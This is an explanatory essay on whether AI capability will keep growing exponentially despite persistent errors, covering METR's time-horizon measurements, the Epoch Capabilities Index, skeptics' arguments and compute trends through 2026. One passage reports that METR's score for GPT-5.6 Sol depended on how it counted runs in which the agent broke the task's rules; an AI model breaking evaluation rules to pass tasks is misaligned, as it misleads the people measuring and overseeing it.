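# Exponential AI progress and persistent AI errors: why researchers disagree about what comes next

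## The two claims and the terms they use

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build their best-known products on language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it produces an answer by repeating that prediction. Test scores for these models have risen for years, exponentially on several measures, but the models also make mistakes, some of them elementary. Trend forecasters expect rapid further progress mainly because measured capability has grown exponentially. Skeptics argue that the persistent errors show limits in current AI systems that the trend lines do not capture.

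Both sides found material for their arguments in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, which he had worked out with Anthropic's language model, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. The certification covers the mathematics, but the only account of Claude's share in the work comes from Alpöge, who is an Anthropic employee. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)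 quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that nobody yet has a level-5 autonomous car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports the replies to LeCun that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before learning to drive.

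Driving is a slightly odd test for a program that learned from text, but the complaint also applies to desk work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has a commercial reason to deny it, yet he told an interviewer in the spring of 2026 that his company's models still fail at some "very basic tasks that a human can do". R&D World reported that he called the technology "very jagged". Jagged capability has become the usual name for strong performance on some tasks and weak performance on others that people find no harder.

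*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, gives rough estimates of the gap for agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task of many steps. Redwood estimated how long a task agents can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. On software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, that length seems to be around 20 times greater than on the standard task suite of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. On tasks drawn at random from the internal work of AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap of roughly 40 to 60 times between easily checked work and ordinary company work, for the same generation of systems. These are one group's estimates, and Redwood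 thinks the 20 could well be over 100.

### What a score counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass, and the error rate is the share that fail. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts steps or whole tasks, because a system that gets one step in a hundred wrong can still fail most of the long tasks it starts.

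Averages also hide how failures are distributed. A system that scores 90% on a benchmark of office jobs might do nine kinds of job perfectly and always fail at a tenth, in which case an employer can give the tenth kind to a person and leave the rest to the system. Or it might fail unpredictably at one job in ten, whatever the kind, in which case somebody has to check all of them.

### Exponential growth

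Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. The invented figures below show the length of task an agent can do, starting at one hour. In the linear column, the length grows by an hour every four months. In the exponential column, it doubles every four months. In the S-curve column, it starts at almost the same pace as the exponential but has a ceiling of 50 hours.

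| Months elapsed | Linear (hours) | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 5 | 16 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 6 | 32 | 19.8 |
| 24 | 7 | 64 | 28.3 |

After one year, the S-curve is at 7 hours and the exponential is at 8, a difference too small to detect with noisy measurements. After two years, the S-curve is at less than half the exponential. Nobody can tell from the first year's data alone which curve they are on, and much of the argument between the two sides stems from this uncertainty.

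Researchers usually draw such data on a logarithmic chart, where equal ratios take up equal space on the vertical axis, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 32 to 64. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this chart because each doubling takes the same time and raises the line by the same amount. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has doubling time T, its size after time t is N = N₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂N = log₂N₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. An upward bend in the line means the doubling time is shrinking, while a downward bend means growth has become slower than exponential, though the quantity may still be rising quickly.

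Small changes in the doubling time change projected dates considerably. Going from one hour to 64 hours takes six doublings, which is two years if each doubling takes four months and three and a half years if each takes seven.

Linear progress isn't necessarily slow, either. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates in several ways when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones. Its linear extrapolation of "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which research to pursue, gave an earlier date than its exponential extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds them up. The choice of quantity and starting point matters at least as much as the shape of the curve.

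### The trend forecasters' claim

The strongest form of the claim is that capability has doubled at a steady or quickening pace through many generations of models, and that at every point people could accurately list things the latest model got wrong, but the next models could do most of them. One person who answered LeCun in November made this point by telling him that he sounded "like I did in 2024 mocking ChatGPT" for failing to count the letter R in "strawberry".

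Skeptics tend to overlook that benchmark scores already count failures, which strengthens the forecasters' case. When a system's score rises on tasks of fixed difficulty, it is failing less often at them, so pointing out that it still makes mistakes adds no new information. A mistake counts against the trend only if it is of a kind that the benchmarks do not sample or that does not become less common as scores rise.

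Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project and contributed to the Lifland forecast, holds close to the strongest form of the view. Mother Jones reported that he said in November 2026 that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". By an intelligence explosion he means that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Brockman's version is milder and addresses the errors directly. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at virtually any intellectual task, within a couple of years, and he expects it to still be jagged. But he thinks the floor, meaning the worst performance at computer work, will rise until it is good enough for almost everything.

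The record of repaired mistakes is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows that engineers can remove particular errors but not how many unfamiliar ones remain. People remember the "strawberry" error because it was both famous and fixed.

### The skeptics' claim

Skeptics can accept that error rates are falling. Their best argument is that the rates may be heading for a floor above zero. The clearest statement of this argument is in *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Will Prove in the End to be a Dead End* (Ephektikoi, 2026), a pseudonymous essay written with AI assistance. The essay carries no authority, but its reasoning can be judged on its merits. Ephektikoi's premise is that a method that works by likelihood will always produce some wrong answers. If so, we should expect error rates to drop steeply and then flatten, and the steep drop doesn't show where they will flatten.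 Ephektikoi argues that falling error rates would refute the skeptics only if the floor were at or below the error rate of a good professional.

That last condition is useful because it turns a disagreement about principle into one about how high the floor is. A floor of one error in ten thousand tasks would trouble almost nobody, while one in twenty would rule out much unsupervised work. Nobody can tell from the early part of the curve where the floor is, for the same reason that nobody can tell the S-curve from the exponential in the first year of the table.

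The skeptics' other main argument is that useful autonomy requires reliability, meaning consistent and predictable success, and that a system can have a high average success rate without being reliable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, has argued this for years. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeated that the models lack reliability and "remain poor at following instructions", and pointed to companies that rehired people after boasting that AI had replaced them, but gave no error rates. He also acknowledged that things may be improving, but objected that they "may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". This claim about pace and money is much weaker than a claim that the technology has stopped improving.

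Marcus also objects to extrapolation itself. In a lecture quoted by R&D World, he said that the scaling laws, the regularities by which larger models trained on more data perform better, are only "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and that Moore's Law ran out. It did, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades first, and anyone who had predicted an early end would have been wrong for most of a career. Forecasters can therefore cite the example as easily as Marcus can. He also has an answer to "strawberry". He says he has heard for a quarter of a century that a little more data would solve the remaining problems next year.

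LeCun attributes the limit to the models' training data. In an interview that IT之家 covered on 30 November 2026 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he argued that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and compared the data a large model receives with what a young child sees. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) at about three bytes each. He rounds this to 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. Raw bytes are a crude measure, since most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. The argument covers only training on text, whereas developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a right answer. Still,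 his argument would explain why the failures cluster in tasks that involve the physical world.

### Between the two

Many informed people accept that AI has progressed but doubt the forecasts. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving team, said in October 2025 that the industry's "year of agents" would be more accurately called "the decade of agents". According to Understanding AI, a newsletter whose author holds a similar view, he found existing agents extremely impressive but thought several major changes of method were still to come. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his remarks illustrate this position but may not reflect his current view.

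Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's systems AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he thought they still could not learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. The Riemann proof has since somewhat weakened his point about breakthroughs, but not his point about learning from experience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in August in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

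### Three questions that people run together

How capable AI systems are now, how fast they are improving, and how reliable they must be before they matter are separate questions. An answer to one doesn't settle the other two, but people arguing in public regularly treat it as if it did. LeCun's remark about driving, for example, describes the present, so Kokotajlo could agree with all of it without changing his forecast.

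The question about present capability may not have a single answer. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success at individual tasks, even at open problems in mathematics, is not enough to show general intelligence, which requires dependable performance in unfamiliar conditions. They are right under their definition, but a system can lack general intelligence in that sense and still transform any field in which it is strong.

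The most recent evidence on speed is contested. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models, but Anthropic redacted the most important data. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI published fuller data on its own models two weeks later and found only a small increase on a similar metric. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but has since grown less comfortable with them. His main argument doesn't depend on those findings. He argues that faster AI research is evidence about AI research, and that systems that beat top experts at everything else might still have to wait for data that is slow to collect in other fields.

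How reliable a system must be depends on how much harm a failure does and on who catches it. This makes the Riemann proof less puzzling. Alpöge said his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages, and nobody needed to trust any of them because Lean rejects wrong steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts "fuzzy and statistical" AI models with a proof-checker that is "hyper-literal and remorseless". With such a checker, a model can be wrong most of the time and still produce a theorem. A car in traffic has no such checker, and most office work is checked only by a colleague with limited time. Redwood's estimates fit this pattern, since the longest tasks are in areas where checking is easy. A forecaster who extrapolates from checkable work and a skeptic who collects failures from uncheckable work may both be describing the same systems accurately.

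## How the growth in task length is measured

Trend forecasters base much of their case on one chart, which METR published in March 2025 and has since extended. It plots language models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete as an agent at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. With time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a rising straight line.

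The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, though people often misread an eight-hour horizon as meaning that an agent works alone for eight hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its running estimates, counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the problems out.

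### From tasks to a trend line

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven were eight-hour research engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

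METR then hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no such times and used their own estimates.

On the two sets of longer tasks, the professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%). A 50% success rate is therefore a higher standard than it sounds, at least on these tasks. The method also discards the times of everyone who failed, so each task's length is based only on the people who succeeded at it.

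METR then ran the agents about eight times per task. A program scored every run, and METR converted each score to a pass or a fail using a threshold that represents human performance. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time humans took. The agent's horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The last step was to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

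Release dates are used only in this last step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, stress this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data that is otherwise quite critical. Fitting the individual horizons doesn't force them to grow exponentially, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that they did.

Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed between models. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in only two of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. Some of the growth in the horizon therefore came from agents recovering from their mistakes rather than making fewer of them.

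### The curve, and the horizon at 80%

The fitted curve has two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon h and a steepness b. If t is the time a task takes a person, the agent's chance of completing it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so the chance of success is one half whatever the value of b. The chance rises towards 1 for shorter tasks and falls towards 0 for longer ones, at a rate set by the steepness b. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2^b.

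The horizon at any other success rate follows from the same curve. For 80%, set p(t) to 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^b = 1.25, so (t/h)^b = 1/4, and therefore

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, are at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.16 times the second. Setting 4^(1/b) equal to 5.16 gives 1/b of about 1.18 and b of about 0.85. The curve then predicts the following.

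| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 h 06 min | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 24% |

The bottom row is mostly calculated rather than measured, since METR has hardly any tasks that long. The 16-hour figure is also a lower bound. If the true figure were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, b would be about 0.6, and the success rate would fall more slowly as tasks got longer.

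The 80% horizon matters to the dispute because skeptics can fairly say that succeeding half the time is a poor standard for work. If agents had lengthened their 50% horizons only by getting lucky more often on long tasks, the 80% horizon should have grown more slowly. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the error. But the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter throughout, so at that pace agents reach a given task length more than a year later under the stricter standard.

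One model, Claude Opus 4.5, did show the lag. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original tasks its time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. That is a ratio of nearly 11, which puts b below 0.6. If later models had stayed at that ratio, skeptics would have had a good argument that the 50% figure was growing faster than dependable performance. Mythos Preview's ratio of about five is back in the old range, although the two models were tested on different versions of the task suite and the true ratio for Mythos may be higher.

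Many jobs require a success rate well above 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at 99% but hasn't measured it. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, some of which an agent completes on every run and some on none.

### Seven months, four months or three

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The figures below for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from that release. The GPT-2 figure comes from the 2025 paper, and the last two figures were added later.

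| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 01 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 09 min |
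| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The measured growth rate of task length depends on the starting date. The doubling time was about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
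|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 release | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 release | 89 days | 17 times |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 8 times |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and Anthropic gave a doubling time of roughly four months in June. A post titled *METR Time Horizons* estimated from the January release that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Four months seems the sensible estimate to use, with 89 days at the fast end of what the data allow.

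On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling every four months, a 20% drop equals less than six weeks of progress. The January doubling times predate the correction and are probably a little too short, because they rely on the higher horizons for recent models.

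Changing the tasks made more difference than the correction did. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, for largely the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of GPT-4's two versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR considers the new suite better and thinks its mix of difficulty is probably slightly different. But replacing a third of the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, so the trend is not known to within a few weeks. METR published no confidence interval for the period since 2024.

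Nguyen and Fithian found another reason to be cautious about the recent acceleration. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relation from the data, using 26 models and all 228 tasks. Their curve predicted success on held-out data better than METR's did. Difficulty was close to linear over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly harder for an AI than a three-minute one. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

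Frontier models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of their apparent speed in those years. It can't explain the later growth, because GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all lie above 30 minutes, where each doubling is again about equally hard. The horizon still more than tripled in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, although the intervals on these models are very wide.

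### Where the scale runs out

To measure how long a task a model can complete, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, but the best models can now do nearly every task in the suite. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and since May 2026 METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had timed people on only five, and the other lengths are estimates.

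Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from five to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein, who wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour about a year before. The doubling time over that year was therefore about five months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was five hours, and about two months if it was 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real.

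The wide intervals make each model's horizon uncertain, but they affect the long-run trend less. Most of the error comes from the choice of tasks in the suite. An unusually easy set raises every model's horizon together, which moves the trend line up but barely changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one horizon. Skeptics can reasonably cite an interval of five to 66 hours to question the latest estimate, but it is weak evidence against six years of growth from seconds to hours.

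METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and produced three incompatible estimates of task length. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), they ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the agent broke the rules. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if task length doubles every four months.

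METR also doesn't measure every model. By the summer of 2026 it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. These gaps make the recent trend harder to judge, but they give no reason to think it has changed. METR compared different curves on the data up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It chose not to fit an S-curve because data without a slowdown can't show where growth would level off.

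### Tidy tasks

The other complaint is that the tasks differ from real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and he draws much of his evidence from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program has to be able to score every task, which rules out most work that needs judgment. No task involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require rationing a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of its own peers.

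Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is good evidence against the claim that progress is confined to the tidiest puzzles, but it only partly answers Witkin, since even the messiest task in the suite had an automatic scorer. When METR later had people judge agents' work as a whole instead of using an automatic scorer, performance dropped substantially.

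The measured task length also depends on who is timed. METR had contractors make some fixes that its own software still needed, and they took five to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly the work that takes a capable newcomer two hours, but might take someone who knows the project 20 minutes.

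If the human times are too long by the same factor for every task, the whole trend line shifts but its slope stays the same. Witkin's point about the sample therefore bears mainly on the line's level. An error that varies with task length changes the slope, and with it the estimated growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on their own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long the easiest fixes take, which would make older models look worse than they were and growth look faster.

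METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a looser version of the method to benchmarks in other domains, including computer use and self-driving, using less robust data. The rates of improvement were generally similar to the original seven-month doubling time. The time horizons themselves differed widely, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. LeCun's complaint about cars is consistent with these findings, since a domain can start far behind and still improve at the usual pace.

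On 20 November 2026, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its latest attempt to deal with both the missing long tasks and the tidiness of the original tasks. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models' judgment was weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

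Those last results are good evidence for the skeptics, because METR has little incentive to cast doubt on its own chart. But they show performance at only one point in time. Researchers would need to test several generations of models on the same tasks to find out whether judgment improves more slowly than coding or only started lower.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's scale has a natural unit but covers a narrow range of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks, but the points don't correspond to anything outside the index.

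Simply averaging the results wouldn't work. Models take different tests, some tests are much harder than others, and old ones stop being informative once everybody scores near 100%. The ECI instead belongs to a family of methods called item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. The statistical model gives every AI an ability and every test a difficulty, and infers both together from the scores. In its simplest form,

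expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is the steepness of the test. An AI whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

A made-up example shows how this compares AIs that never took the same test. Let a be 1. System A scores 88% on an easy test, and system B scores 50% on a hard one. System C takes both and scores 50% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. A score of 50% means that a system's ability equals the test's difficulty, so C's ability equals the difficulty of the easy test. A score of 12% means that ability is about two units below difficulty, so the hard test is about two units harder than the easy one. A's 88% puts its ability about two units above the difficulty of the easy test, and B's 50% puts its ability level with the difficulty of the hard test. A and B are therefore equally able, despite their different scores. With hundreds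 of overlapping results, the computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all of them.

METR's curve has a similar form. The logarithm of the odds of success is b × (ln h − ln t), which is again an ability minus a difficulty. METR fixes the difficulty in advance from human working time, while Epoch estimates it from the AIs' own results. According to Nguyen and Fithian, doing without an external measure of difficulty lets the ECI combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

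Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A company's figure for frontier progress deserves some caution, but this one is close to Epoch's.

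Linear growth of fourteen points each year is consistent with METR's exponential growth in hours, because the ability term in METR's curve is b × ln h. That term rises linearly if h doubles at a steady rate and b stays constant.

In the model, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a test of given steepness by the same factor, wherever the AI started. The change in the score, however, depends heavily on the starting point. A gain that takes an AI from 50% to 73% on one test would take it from 95% to 98% on an easier test of the same steepness. So when a benchmark "flattens" near the top, the underlying ability may still be rising as fast as before.

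A point means much less outside the model. The zero is arbitrary, so an AI with a score of 160 isn't twice as capable as one with 80. Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability* (2026), arguing that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Without such units, he thinks, questions like whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall have no good answer.

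He is right about points, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that hours have the same problem. But many forecasts don't need equal units. A forecast that an agent will be able to complete a month-long software project by a given date can be checked, even if nobody can say how much "more capable" the agent would then be. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to that point, a horizon of 167 working hours, and their central estimate was mid-2029. Getting there from 16 hours takes about 3.4 more doublings, which is 14 months at four months per doubling and nearly two years at the old rate of seven months.

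A single score also hides the uneven performance across subjects that started the argument. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The four-point gap between first and third represents about three months of progress at the current pace. But Epoch's Jaeho Lee computed separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

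Converting ECI points into hours is riskier still. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores far exceed what companies see on their own research tasks. Epoch, which produces the index, has had a similar experience. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

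## What drives the trend and what could bend it

AI models have become more capable because companies have kept increasing what goes into them. Companies train models with more computing power, use that power more efficiently, have models attempt problems with checkable answers during training, and use more computation to respond to each prompt. More recently, they have used models to help develop their successors. The trend can continue as long as these inputs keep growing or new ones replace them, so forecasts of capability depend largely on what happens to the inputs.

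### Compute and algorithms

In September 2026 Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the published growth estimates. Most of them are rough.

| Input | Growth per year | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models | 4 to 5 times | Little data since 2024 |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips | 3.3 times | Covers every use of the chips |
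| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 10 times | Researchers have to infer it |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times | Counts everyone, not only researchers |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3 times | Investors pay for much of the spending |

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if it triples, a company can train an equally good model with a third of the compute. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they take the total improvement, subtract what the extra compute should have achieved, and credit the rest to algorithms. Any mistake about compute therefore ends up in the estimate for algorithms, which is partly why the estimates range from 3 to 10.

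These figures are still good enough for a rough check on the trend. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. Compute that grows 4.5-fold a year doubles a little over twice, which adds about 10 points. A yearly tripling in algorithmic efficiency adds another 7. The total of 17 is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024, so these two inputs can account for the whole trend.

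By the same arithmetic, if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the ECI would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 17, and the time horizon would double every nine or ten months instead of every four. Progress would probably slow even more than that, because better algorithms seem to depend on more compute. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Researchers also need compute to test ideas. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

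Compute growth is unlikely to halt completely, but it could slow. Training runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the largest runs take a rising share of it, which can't continue indefinitely. If training compute grew only as fast as that stock, 3.3 times a year, the ECI would rise by about two fewer points a year, a change that would be hard to see on a chart. Money is a more serious constraint. AI companies depend on investors who expect much larger revenues later, and the economy may not grow fast enough for investment to keep multiplying. Electricity and building sites are also limited, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

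Some researchers think a lack of high-quality data could hold models back, while others argue that better algorithms let companies get more out of the data they have. Filtering bad text out of the training set may help only once, but companies can keep producing new practice tasks, partly by using AI models.

### Practice on checkable tasks, and longer answers

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, in September 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. This training works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

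Reinforcement learning may have produced a burst of growth that companies cannot repeat. If it takes 1% of a training budget, a company can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the run five and a half times as expensive, so *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent pace will slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute spending.

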